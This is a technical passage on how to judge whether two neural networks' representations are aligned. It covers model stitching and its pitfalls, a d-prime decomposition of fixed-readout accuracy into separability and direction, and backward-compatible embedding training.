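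They also joined networks that had learned quite different tasks. One recognised ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound), and they fed it activations for ten ImageNet classes. Another had trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer predicts the class, so a network has to use shape. The table gives the accuracy of the top answer, and its last row shows the accuracy a stitched network had to reach to count as compatible.

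| Networks join before | Noise into ImageNet network | ImageNet classes into birdsong network | ImageNet network into Stylized network | Stylized network into ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% | 58.4% | 10.6% |
| Block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% | 58.6% | 11.2% |
| Block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% | 61.5% | 17.6% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 46.2% | 65.3% | 30.3% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 75.6% | 70.4% | 45.5% |
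| Final classifier | 100% | 88.4% | 74.3% | 49.2% |
| Accuracy to reach | 76.1% | 78.0% | 60.2% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is weaker than it looks because the stitched network passes only at the final classifier. That classifier is linear, so the fitted map amounts to a refitted readout, and the 88.4% shows only that ten ImageNet classes are easy to separate in the activations fed into the map. The noise result at block 3 is much stronger evidence, because many frozen nonlinear layers follow the map and still sort 1,000 meaningless clusters almost perfectly.

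Smith and colleagues think that most of their joins worked because the activations formed well-separated clusters, regardless of what had put each input into its cluster. To illustrate, they widened the noise clusters fed into an MNIST network whose own accuracy was 98%. Accuracy fell from 99.7% at a cluster radius of 0.5 to 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0. Random noise could therefore score higher or lower than the network's own activations, depending on the radius they chose.

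The Stylized results fit this diagnosis too. Accuracy at the final classifier was close to what the network that supplied the early layers achieved alone on the same pictures. The ImageNet network scores 76.1% alone and 74.3% when stitched, and the Stylized network scores 56.2% and 49.2%. The early layers' ability to separate the classes limited the stitched accuracy.

But separated clusters don't guarantee success. When Smith and colleagues fed noise into VGG19, a network of a different design, repeated attempts gave accuracies between 40% and 80%. They could not tell whether no good map existed or training had failed to find one.

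The diagnosis also casts doubt on Bansal and colleagues' control, in which an untrained network stitched badly into a trained one. Smith and colleagues stitched an untrained network into the greyscale digit network, fitted the map on colour patches, and got 100% accuracy at every layer. They describe the map and the later layers together as "a complex but fixed probe". A linear probe on the same kind of untrained network also classified the patches perfectly, but its accuracy on greyscale digits fell from 98% in the early layers to 83% just before the classifier. An untrained network can therefore pass or fail the control depending on how well its random layers keep the classes apart.

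### How much depends on the fitted map

Smith and colleagues fitted a map in all of these experiments, and their test with shifted labels shows how much that map can contribute to accuracy. They trained a network on greyscale digits, cut it in two, and fitted a map to rejoin the halves using labels that were off by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. When the cut was at a later layer, the stitched network did as well on the shifted labels as the original had on the true ones, though it did somewhat worse when the cut was at an early layer.

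The original network gives the true label to 99% of the pictures, so without a map it would score at most 1% on the shifted labels. Nearly all of the success therefore came from the map. This shows that a good score doesn't require an activation to stand for the same thing on both sides of the join. But the two halves belong to one network and share all their information, so the test doesn't show that networks with different information can pass.

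Constraining the map did not solve the problem. Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in a map from a colour-trained network to a shape-trained one. Under a mild penalty, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher. Stronger penalties lowered it at many layers, but they also stopped the colour-trained network from being compatible with itself. Fitting a map does not always require class labels. In another experiment, they joined the encoder of a network that compresses pictures of clothes to the decoder of one that reconstructs digits, and fitted the map by pairing nearby codes from the two networks. The decoder produced recognisable digits from pictures of clothes.

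These results are therefore less relevant to a readout applied without a fitted map. With no map to move the red patches to where the digit network's zeros lie, they would land there only by chance. If such a readout scores 82% where guessing would give 10%, the two networks must share more than the existence of clusters, because the clusters also have to be in the right places.

An exception arises if B was trained with A's readout frozen on top of it. Gradient descent would then have moved B's activations to the correct side of the readout's boundaries, using whichever cue was easiest, so training would have served the same purpose as the map. This explanation doesn't apply if B changed without any feedback from that readout.

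### Testing which inputs the networks treat alike

Athanasiadis and colleagues agree with this criticism of stitching but propose a repair called invariance-aware stitching. A network that relies on colour gives nearly the same activations to any two pictures with the same colour, however different their shapes. The repaired method checks whether the other network also treats such pairs alike.

1. For each training picture $u$, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until B's activations at the join nearly match its activations for $u$. Call the new picture $u'$.
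2. Run the whole of A on $u'$ and record its output, $a(u')$.
3. Write $b(u')$ for B's activations at the join, and fit the map $T$ so that A's later layers reproduce that output:

$$\min_T \; \sum_i L\big(h_A(T(b(u_i'))),\, a(u_i')\big).$$

4. Measure how well the stitched network agrees with A on ordinary test pictures.

Because $b(u')$ is almost equal to $b(u)$, the map learns to turn B's activations for an ordinary picture into whatever A produces for $u'$. If A responds to $u$ and $u'$ in the same way, this is ordinary stitching. But if B has learned to recognise cats by a single red pixel, $u'$ needs only that pixel, and the rest can be noise. A's response to the noise has little to do with cats, so the learned map fails on the test pictures.

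Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched early layers from four networks to the later layers of one CIFAR-10 classifier. The four were the classifier itself, a copy trained from different random weights, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network trained on pictures in which the colour of an added pixel indicated the class. They compared the stitched network's full list of class probabilities with the original classifier's. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at deep layers for all four. Under invariance-aware stitching, agreement fell more sharply the more the networks' training differed, and it soon reached chance for the network that relied on the added pixel.

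Ordinary stitching failed to single out the pixel network even with direct matching, which uses no labels. Each class had its own pixel colour, so B's grouping by pixel and A's grouping by object put the same pictures together, and a map could match the groups using only the activations. For the same reason, accuracy through a fixed readout could be misleading even without a map. If B starts as a copy of A and further training shifts it from objects to pixels, its activations might stay on the correct side of A's boundaries. Testing on pictures without the pixels would reveal the change. The networks trained with pixels did barely better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10.

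In a further experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a network trained on ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 classifier and fitted the map on pictures with added pixels whose colours marked the class. Neither network had seen this cue in training. When they reassigned the colours among the classes, agreement dropped under ordinary stitching, so the map itself had learned to use the pixels. The drop was much smaller under the invariance-aware version, and often close to zero.

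Ordinary stitching had suggested that robust networks, which are trained to withstand adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors), were similar to networks without such training. Invariance-aware stitching showed differences between the two groups and the most similarity between pairs of robust networks.

The repair works only if the targets come from A. When Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted the map with the correct labels instead, the fit used no information about A's response to $u'$, and the pixel network again looked similar.

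The method may also be too strict. The pictures $u'$ start as noise and need not resemble any input that either network would receive in use. Two networks could respond alike to every natural photograph and still differ on these. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity for checking the scores. In one test with a large vision transformer, fitting the map to A's outputs failed to recover even the trivial map from a network to itself. Part of the method can still be used with an unmapped readout, without any fitting. An investigator can create $u'$ from B and check whether A gives $u$ and $u'$ the same output.

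### One function, many hidden layers

The networks discussed so far had different representations because they had learned from different cues. Representations can also differ when two networks compute exactly the same function of the input. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out how much they can differ in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity.

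Such a network turns an input $u$ into hidden activations $uW_1$ and then into an output $uW_1W_2$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $W_1Q$ and $W_2$ by $Q^{-1}W_2$ leaves the output the same, because $Q^{-1}$ cancels $Q$. But the hidden activations change from $H$ to $HQ$, where each matrix has one row per input, and the matrix of dot products between their rows goes from $HH^{\top}$ to $HQQ^{\top}H^{\top}$. These two matrices are equal for every $H$ only if $Q$ is orthogonal.

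Consider a network with two hidden units that copies its inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, using the identity matrix for both $W_1$ and $W_2$. If $Q$ multiplies the first hidden unit by 10, the dot product of the first input's hidden representation with itself rises from 1 to 100, while the second's stays at 1. A new readout that divides the first unit by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But the old readout, kept fixed, now gives $(10,0)$ for the first input instead of $(1,0)$.

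A matrix $Q$ leaves the old and new hidden layers linearly related, so they would still be identical under CCA. The remaining freedom comes from parts of the input that don't matter for the task. The first layer can copy such a part into a spare hidden unit with any weight, provided the readout weight on that unit is zero. No linear map can then recover this part from the hidden layer of a network that left it out.

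Braun and colleagues derive a formula describing every hidden layer that solves a given task with the lowest possible error. These layers can have almost any similarity matrix. For a task of placing items in a tree of categories, they chose weights that make the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, but the similarities between its activations do not reflect the tree.

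This freedom survives if one considers only solutions whose overall input-output map $W_1W_2$ is as small as possible. It disappears in two families of solutions, where the similarity matrix follows entirely from the training data:

- In the *minimum weight-norm* family, the sum of all squared weights is as small as possible.
- In the *minimum representation-norm* family, the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared readout weights is as small as possible.

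Within each family, any two hidden layers differ only by a rotation or reflection on the training inputs. The two families generally have different similarity matrices unless the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. So even two minimal solutions to the same task can have different representations if they minimise different quantities.

Braun and colleagues also let networks wander at random among solutions to the same task and tested a linear decoder trained on the starting hidden layer. The decoder's error grew quickly, although the networks' outputs on the task stayed the same. A fixed readout's accuracy can therefore also fall without any change in what the network does. Neuroscientists face the same problem because neural activity often drifts over time even when the behaviour it accompanies is stable.

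### Noise that restores a shared structure

If almost any hidden layer can pass the same test, it is puzzling that trained networks so often resemble one another. Braun and colleagues looked for a pressure that would favour the two restricted families. Good performance on new data doesn't favour them, because in their networks almost any hidden layer can reach the lowest achievable error on a second dataset. Resistance to input noise doesn't favour them either, because such noise passes through the product $W_1W_2$, and the error it adds doesn't depend on how that product is split between the two layers.

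Noise in the weights is different. Errors in the readout weights multiply the hidden activations, and errors in the first layer pass through the readout weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $P$ training inputs is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\big(\lVert H \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2 + c\big),$$

where $c$ is the same for all solutions. Only the minimum representation-norm family makes this as small as possible. In the example with two hidden units, the first two terms add up to 4 for the original network and to about 102 after the stretch. The two networks make identical predictions until someone disturbs their weights.

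A nonlinear network can also keep its predictions while its hidden activations change. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training pictures formed an image of two elephants. Every predicted class on the training set stayed the same. In a separate test, they rewrote trained networks in ways that exactly preserve the output, such as rescaling units or adding useless ones. When noise was added to the weights, the rewritten networks lost accuracy faster than the originals.

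The theorems show which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. Training from small initial weights tends to find solutions with small norms, and so does weight decay, which penalises squared weights. Two networks trained this way may well have similar hidden layers. But the evidence for that would come from how they were trained or how they respond to weight noise, because their accuracy would be the same whether or not their hidden layers were similar.

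### Directions that a classifier never uses

With a linear readout, one can count how much of a representation its predictions leave unconstrained. A head for $K$ classes gives an input with activations $x$ the scores $xw_k + b_k$. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the predicted class nor the probabilities, so only the differences from one class, say the first, matter:

$$x\,(w_k - w_1) + (b_k - b_1), \qquad k = 2, \dots, K .$$

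There are $K-1$ of these differences, so the head uses at most $K-1$ directions in the layer. On a layer with 256 units, a ten-class head uses at most nine directions and leaves at least 247 unused. B can differ from A in any way along those 247 directions without changing any predictions, so CKA between the networks may be low.

Someone who thinks a working readout is enough for alignment can reply that the directions A's final head doesn't read don't affect A's answers either. That is a fair defence of a claim about those answers alone. But it doesn't show that the networks represent inputs in the same way, because a different probe could find information in one network's 247 unread directions that is missing from the other network.

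Matching probabilities can show alignment when there are many classes. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the $K-1$ vectors $w_k - w_1$. If A's head gives the same probabilities for A's activations $x$ and B's activations $y$, then $(x-y)D = 0$. When the columns of $D$ span the whole space, $x$ must equal $y$, so the networks share coordinates. This requires at least one more class than there are units. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a related result for networks with separate heads. If each head's difference vectors span the activation space and the networks give the same probabilities for every input, their final activations are the same up to an invertible linear map. Language models can have enough classes because each possible next token is a class. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer units in its final layer.

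Even identical probabilities don't show that two models' representations have aligned if the head ignores some directions in the representation. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model whose activations form a curved surface in three dimensions, while its head uses only two. Another model can keep just those two dimensions and give exactly the same probabilities, but no linear map can reconstruct the curved surface from the flat one.

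A test of accuracy also falls far short of showing that two networks' probabilities are identical. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two networks' probabilities can be arbitrarily close, as measured by KL divergence (which is zero when they are identical), while no linear map relates the networks' final activations. This holds even with as many classes as Roeder and colleagues' theorem requires.

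A small version of their construction has four classes and two units. Network A places its clusters for cats, dogs, horses and cars a quarter-turn apart around a circle, in that order. Network B places them in the order cats, horses, dogs, cars. In each network, the head's weight vector for a class points at that class's cluster and has length 10, and the activations have length 1. Both networks give the correct class a probability of about 0.9999, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But cats lie opposite horses in A and opposite dogs in B, and no affine map can turn one arrangement into the other.

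A fixed readout would reveal this difference. Without a map, A's head classifies only the cats and cars correctly when applied to B. The best affine map raises that to three classes out of four. So in this example a fixed readout is a stricter test than comparing the outputs of two complete networks, because B can't use its own head to compensate for its different arrangement.

Comparing the two networks' scores would also reveal that their representations differ. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) measures the average squared distance between two networks' scores before these become probabilities. In the example with four classes, this distance is 200 because each network strongly rules out a different wrong answer. When the distance is small enough, and the scores vary in as many directions as the layer has units, the mean CCA correlation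 between the final layers must be high. KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no class gets a very small probability, and even then the guarantee is usually too weak to be useful. In the four-class example, it limits the squared distance to about 350 million, when the actual value is 200.

Nielsen and colleagues also found this difference when they trained networks to imitate a larger one. Networks that matched the larger network's scores ended up with final layers more similar to its own than networks that matched its probabilities. Linear probes could recover more of the larger network's concepts from those layers, too. An investigator with a fixed readout already has its scores for every input. How closely those scores match between A and B is better evidence of alignment than the share of inputs the readout classifies correctly.

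## Whether the second network aligned or only became easier to read

If training makes B's classes easier to tell apart in every direction, A's readout will usually be more accurate on B, even if B's representation has moved no closer to A's. For two classes, a short calculation separates this effect from a turn of B's representation towards A's readout.

### Separability times direction

Suppose that B's activations for each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that both clouds have the same covariance matrix $S$, which describes how inputs of one class spread around their mean. Let the row vector $m$ be the difference between the two class means. A readout with weights $w$ turns each cloud into a bell curve of scores. The centres of the two curves lie $mw$ apart, and each curve has standard deviation $\sqrt{w^{\top}Sw}$. Statisticians call the distance in standard deviations $d'$ ("d-prime"):

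$$d'(w) = \frac{mw}{\sqrt{w^{\top} S w}} .$$

If the classes are equally common and the threshold lies halfway between the curves, each class's mean is $d'/2$ standard deviations from the threshold, on the correct side. The accuracy is therefore $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

The weights $w^{*} = S^{-1}m^{\top}$ give the largest possible $d'$, which is $d'_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{mS^{-1}m^{\top}} = \sqrt{w^{*\top}Sw^{*}}$. Since $Sw^{*} = m^{\top}$, the distance $mw$ equals $w^{*\top}Sw$, and so

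$$d'(w) = d'_{\text{best}} \times \frac{w^{*\top} S w}{\sqrt{w^{*\top} S w^{*}}\,\sqrt{w^{\top} S w}} .$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the fixed readout and B's best readout, where $S$ defines lengths and angles. It is also the correlation between the two readouts' scores among inputs of the same class. The factor $d'_{\text{best}}$ measures B's separability, so only the cosine depends on A's readout.

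### Three ways to gain nine or ten points

A rise like the one from 73% to 82% in the opening example can have at least three causes. In each row of the table, one thing changes in B while A's readout stays the same.

| What changes in B | Best $d'$ | Cosine | Fixed accuracy | Fixed AUC | Refitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classes separate better | 2 → 3 | 0.6 | 72.6% → 81.6% | 0.80 → 0.90 | 84.1% → 93.3% |
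| The best readout turns towards A's | 2 | 0.6 → 0.9 | 72.6% → 81.6% | 0.80 → 0.90 | 84.1% |
| A shift in the scores disappears | 2 | 0.9 | 71.6% → 81.6% | 0.90 | 84.1% |

Better class separation in B raises the accuracy of both the fixed and the refitted readout by about nine points. Rotating B's best readout toward the fixed one raises the fixed readout's accuracy but not the refitted one's. Only the second change should be called alignment, although with two classes it concerns a single direction.

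In the last row, $d'$ is 1.8 throughout, but the scores on B start out shifted by one standard deviation relative to the threshold. The mean of one class is then 1.9 standard deviations on the correct side, so 97.1% of its inputs are classified correctly. The mean of the other class is 0.1 standard deviations on the wrong side, so only 46.0% of its inputs are. Average accuracy is 71.6%, and it rises to 81.6% once the shift is removed. Removing the shift brings B's activations closer to A's along $w$, but this doesn't count as alignment if one treats representations that differ only by a constant as equivalent.

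The fixed readout's accuracy on each network isn't enough to distinguish a shift in the scores relative to the threshold, better class separation, and a rotation of the representation. A shift alone can change accuracy but not AUC, because it preserves the order of the scores. Refitting the readout on each network helps distinguish the other two, because better separation raises the refitted accuracy and rotation alone doesn't. Real changes will usually mix all three.

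The cosine can rise even if B's class means don't move. Suppose B has two units, the class means differ by $(1.2, 1.6)$, the noise in each unit has standard deviation 1, and A's readout uses only the first unit. The best $d'$ is 2 and the cosine is 0.6. If the first unit's noise falls to a standard deviation of 2/3 and the means stay the same, the fixed accuracy rises to 81.6%, the refitted accuracy to 88.6% and the cosine to 0.75. The cosine rises because B's best readout has turned to rely more on the quieter unit.

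### Correcting for separability

Dividing the fixed accuracy by the refitted accuracy doesn't fully correct for separability. When the classes separate better and the cosine stays at 0.6, the ratio still rises from 86.3% to 87.4%. Subtracting the 50% that guessing would achieve from both accuracies makes the rise larger, from 66% to 73%. If the best $d'$ reaches 6, the plain ratio is 96.5% even though the cosine is still 0.6, because both readouts are close to 100% accuracy.

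The ratio of the two $d'$ values doesn't have this flaw, because it equals the cosine. Tsatsos calls this ratio the share of separation that a transferred probe keeps, and computes each $d'$ from an AUC as $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$. Shifting the threshold changes neither the AUC nor $d'$.

After this conversion, the AUCs given earlier for Qwen2.5-14B correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.80 for the fixed probe on the base model, 2.05 for the same probe on the instruction-tuned model, and 2.34 for a probe refitted to the instruction-tuned model. The fixed probe captured only about 87% of the separation that the refitted probe found, but it still improved because the separation available in the instruction-tuned model was about 30% larger.

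The conversion wasn't needed to rule out alignment as the source of this gain. No model is better aligned with the base model A than A itself, so if a readout scores higher on B than on A, the excess can't come from B's resemblance to A. Tsatsos's other gains probably also arose because the successor models were easier to read, since refitted probes did better on all eight of them than the original probes did on the base models.

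The formula also shows why an ordinary angle between two directions can be misleading. Tsatsos measured rotations of 30 to 35 degrees in models distilled from a stronger reasoning model. If the clouds were round and nothing else had changed, the transferred probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. When the clouds aren't round, a large rotation into directions where the activations hardly vary may reduce the readout's separation very little.

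This correction has limits. A readout refitted on a few hundred examples will usually perform worse than the best one, so the ratio tends to overstate the cosine. Near the ceiling, a small error in the AUC becomes a large error in $d'$. The clouds may also have different shapes in the two classes. With more than two classes, the decomposition applies to each pair of classes separately, so no single cosine describes the whole readout.

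### A shifted threshold and a changed scale

Changing the scale of B's activations can misplace a threshold, as adding a constant to them can. Suppose A's readout puts its threshold at a score of 5, and the two classes have mean scores of 4.1 and 5.9 with a standard deviation of 1. If B's activations are all five-sixths the size of A's, the midpoint between the class means falls to about 4.17 and the standard deviation to about 0.83. The threshold is then one standard deviation too high, and accuracy is 71.6%. Multiplying B's activations by 1.2 restores accuracy to 81.6% without changing CKA or the AUC.

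Rescaling a representation doesn't change the accuracy of a readout with several classes and no offsets, because every class's score is multiplied by the same factor and the highest stays highest. It can change the loss, though, which also depends on how large the scores are. If the investigator allows no map between the two networks' representations, a smaller gap in loss, which Almudévar and Ortega equate with usable information, can therefore come from a change of scale alone.

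Tsatsos's probes give a limited example of this problem in real models. Tsatsos also tested them on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The same probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Yet their AUC for telling harmless from toxic prompts in this set changed by no more than 0.042. The probes still ranked the prompts about as well as before, so the scores had probably moved relative to the threshold. An investigator who went from a distilled model to its base model and looked only at false alarms could easily mistake the improvement for alignment.

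### Wider networks and tighter clusters

Many ordinary improvements to a network, such as adding units, raise its separability. If B's width doubles, and the new units are as informative as the old ones and have independent noise, the best $d'$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from 2 to 2.83, and refitted accuracy rises from 84.1% to 92.1%. A fixed readout that still uses only the original units would stay at 72.6%, and its cosine would fall from 0.6 to 0.42. An investigator usually gives the readout access to the new units through a fitted map, and then needs to check how much the map itself contributes.

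Training also tends to reduce the spread within classes, and the effect is stronger in wider and deeper networks, according to evidence that Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) collect in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*. If the spread shrinks by a third in every direction, the best $d'$ rises from 2 to 3 and the cosine doesn't change, as in the first row of the table above.

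Ricci and colleagues also prove that tighter clusters are enough to make a new network's activations fit an old network's classes better than the old network's own activations do. Scale every activation vector to length 1, and let $\rho$ be the length of a class's average vector, which approaches 1 as the cluster tightens. If each class's average points in the same direction in both networks, the expected cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between an old and a new activation is

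$$1 - \rho_{\text{old}}\,\rho_{\text{new}} \quad \text{within a class}, \qquad 1 - \rho_{\text{old}}\,\rho_{\text{new}}\cos\theta \quad \text{between classes},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two classes' directions. With $\rho_{\text{old}} = 0.8$, $\rho_{\text{new}} = 0.9$ and $\theta$ of 120 degrees, the distance within a class drops from 0.36 to 0.28, and the distance between classes grows from 1.32 to 1.36. The new activations are better on both counts, and no class direction has moved.

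*Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (Imani, Hu and White, 2021) uses "alignment" to mean that the labels follow the directions in which a network's activations vary most. This measure involves only one network and its labels. Training increased it across the depths, widths and optimisers tested. It increased on the training inputs even when a network was trained on randomly shuffled labels. A network can therefore become much easier to read without learning anything general about its inputs, and a report that "alignment rose during training" may mean only that the network became easier to read.

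### Cleaner data and more of it

Better data could plausibly improve both factors. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same source. They tested how well an input's nearest neighbours in one network predict its nearest neighbours in the other.

For a linear network with one hidden layer, they work out the answer exactly. The training targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. Write SNR for the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, and $\alpha$ for the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. Their alignment measure then depends only on the correlation

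$$\rho = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}} \;\; (\alpha > 1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha\,\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \;\; (\alpha < 1).$$

Cleaner data always raises the correlation, but adding more examples sometimes lowers it. With 200 input dimensions and an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.36 for 100 examples, zero for 200 and 0.83 for 400. It is lowest at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, so noise affects its weights the most.

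Umar and Laio conclude that alignment can improve without performance improving, since networks with $\alpha > 1$ and a higher SNR were better aligned but had the same test error. I think this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on measuring error in absolute units.

 In this model the expected error on new inputs is the noise variance divided by $\alpha - 1$, so the formula for $\alpha > 1$ becomes

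$$\rho = \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{test error}} .$$

The test error relative to the signal therefore completely determines the alignment. The networks with a higher SNR had the same error on a stronger signal, so their relative error was lower.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this reading. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks from the same initial weights on non-overlapping sets of images and replaced some labels with random ones. Wrong labels raised the test error and lowered the alignment, and near the interpolation threshold the error peaked while the alignment dipped. So if someone cleans B's training labels and A's readout then becomes more accurate on B, separability and alignment may both have improved, and the accuracy doesn't show how much each contributed.

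### When alignment appears during training

With longer training, accuracy can keep rising long after alignment has levelled off. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of convolutional networks from different random weights on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. After each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), they found the rotation that best matched one network's activations to the other's, and correlated the matched activations on held-out images. Most of the alignment was present after one epoch, when accuracy was still far below its final level. They found the same when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one, and in networks that learned without labels. Vision transformers also showed no steady increase in alignment after the first epoch, except in the input embedding.

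If A's readout becomes more accurate on B between the second epoch and the tenth, the more likely explanation is that B has become easier to read. The evidence for this has limits, though. A network can learn a lot in one epoch of ImageNet, which contains more than 1.2 million pictures, and Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure when within the epoch the networks aligned. Their correlation also averages over a whole layer, so B's best readout could turn towards A's in a direction with little variance and hardly affect it. They acknowledge that their measures may miss small changes that matter for the task. Finally, they allowed a rotation when comparing the networks, so their results don't apply directly to a readout used without a map.

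Kapoor and colleagues see their findings as a challenge to the idea behind contravariance theory, but the challenge seems only partly successful. Alignment early in training suggests that shared data and architecture account for much of the alignment. However, the theory concerns what good solutions have in common, and networks could acquire those features early.

In one of their comparisons, accuracy and alignment did correlate. They showed trained networks 17 altered versions of ImageNet-style pictures, such as sketches and silhouettes. In deep layers, pairs of networks were more aligned on the versions that they classified more accurately. But this comparison varied the pictures while keeping the networks fixed, so it gives little evidence about what happens when someone trains B further.

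Results for other kinds of network are more mixed. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, with Mamba, a model of a different design. CKA and nearest neighbours already matched after about 4% of Pythia's training, but broader features of its geometry, such as how much of the variance lies along one direction, took until about 25% to settle. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) tracks how closely the predictions of models with different seeds agree. Agreement rose and fell in four phases while the models' loss fell steadily, and the smallest models agreed about as much at the end as at the start. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that training models for longer to predict simulated environments could raise their alignment, lower it or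 leave it unchanged.

### When the readout is part of the training loss

So far, B has changed without any feedback from A's readout. If B's training loss includes that readout, the accuracy has a different meaning.

Nothing makes separately trained networks share coordinates, because output weights can undo any rotation of the activations, as *Measured or Real?* (2026) points out. Freezing those weights removes most of this freedom, because the only rotations that still preserve the scores are those among directions the readout doesn't use. Training therefore has to fit the activations to the readout.

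A network can learn to work with a fixed readout even if the readout is arbitrary. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) replaced the last layer of several image classifiers with fixed weight vectors at right angles to one another, and trained the earlier layers. They scaled the activations to length 1 and let the network learn one overall scale and the offsets.

| Network and data | Learned last layer | Fixed last layer |
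|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet169, ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

A network can therefore reach 75.3% on ImageNet through a readout unrelated to any other network. If the frozen readout had come from A, the same accuracy would show that training had fitted B to the readout, but it would not be evidence that A and B tend towards the same representation.

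Random fixed vectors worked poorly for language modelling, where the classes were about 33,000 words. Fixed vectors from word2vec, which places related words close together, gave a perplexity of 81.2, against 74.1 for learned vectors (lower is better). Hoffer and colleagues suspect that the readout has to reflect how the words relate to one another. If so, success through a frozen readout is more informative on such a task, because an arbitrary readout wouldn't have worked as well.

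### Keeping new embeddings compatible with old ones

Engineers sometimes put an old readout into the loss because they want alignment. A face-search system stores an embedding (the activations of a late layer) for every picture in its gallery. After an update, embeddings from the new network may not be comparable with the stored ones, and recomputing the whole gallery is expensive. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, therefore add a second term to the new network's loss:

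$$L(\text{new classifier, new embeddings}) + \lambda\, L(\text{old classifier, new embeddings}),$$

where the old classifier stays frozen and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. They trained the old network on half of the people in a set of 59,000 celebrities and the new one on all of them. The table shows how many pairs of pictures of the same person each system recognised, at a threshold where it wrongly accepted one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

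| How the new network was trained | New against old embeddings | New against new embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Without the old network | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| With a penalty on the distance to each old embedding | 3.1% | – |
| With the old classifier in the loss | 80.3% | 85.4% |

The old network scored 77.9% against its own embeddings. The network trained without it did much better against its own embeddings but was useless against the old ones. In terms of the decomposition, its separability had risen, but its cosine was close to zero, so their product was too. *Backward-Compatible Aligned Representations via an Orthogonal Transformation Layer* (2024) reports a similar pattern, with scores of 23.3 for the old network, 1.3 for an independent new one against the old embeddings, and 25.1 for one trained by Shen and colleagues' method. The failure was only partial on pictures of pedestrians, where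 Shen and colleagues' independent network scored 26.7 against the old embeddings, compared with 42.9 for the old network alone.

Putting the old classifier in the loss clearly produced alignment, since the score through that classifier rose from 0.0% for an independently trained network to 80.3%. The old network itself scores 77.9%, and the new network can't be better aligned with the old one than the old one is with itself. The last 2.4 points must therefore come from better embeddings that are easier to read, which more training data would explain. Only the comparison with the independently trained network shows the much larger gain from alignment.

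Alignment lowered the new network's accuracy with its own embeddings to 85.4%, 1.6 points less than without the extra term. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) describes such drops as frequent, and *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) warns that matching weaker old embeddings can destroy structure that made the new ones better. A fixed readout's accuracy can therefore rise while a refitted readout's falls, which is the reverse of what happens when B only becomes easier to read.

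Shen and colleagues also had stronger evidence for alignment than high accuracy through the frozen classifier. They compared embeddings directly, on a benchmark of people outside the training task. The old classifier had roughly 29,500 classes and the embedding had 128 units, so the classifier could constrain every direction in the embedding. They then trained a chain of three networks, putting each network's classifier in the loss for the next. The first network's classifier played no direct part in training the third network, but the third network still scored 54.0% against the first network's embeddings, compared with 41.5% for the first network alone.

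Even so, a frozen classifier mainly fixes where each class lies. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, train successive networks with the same fixed classifier, whose class vectors point as far from one another as possible. They prove that old and new embeddings are then compatible on average, provided that the class clusters shrink with each update. But they note that the usual classification loss aligns only the class averages and may not preserve how inputs of the same class lie relative to one another, so they add a term that encourages each input's new embedding to resemble its old one. Without such a term, two networks could place the dog class in the same position but arrange the individual dog images differently within it.

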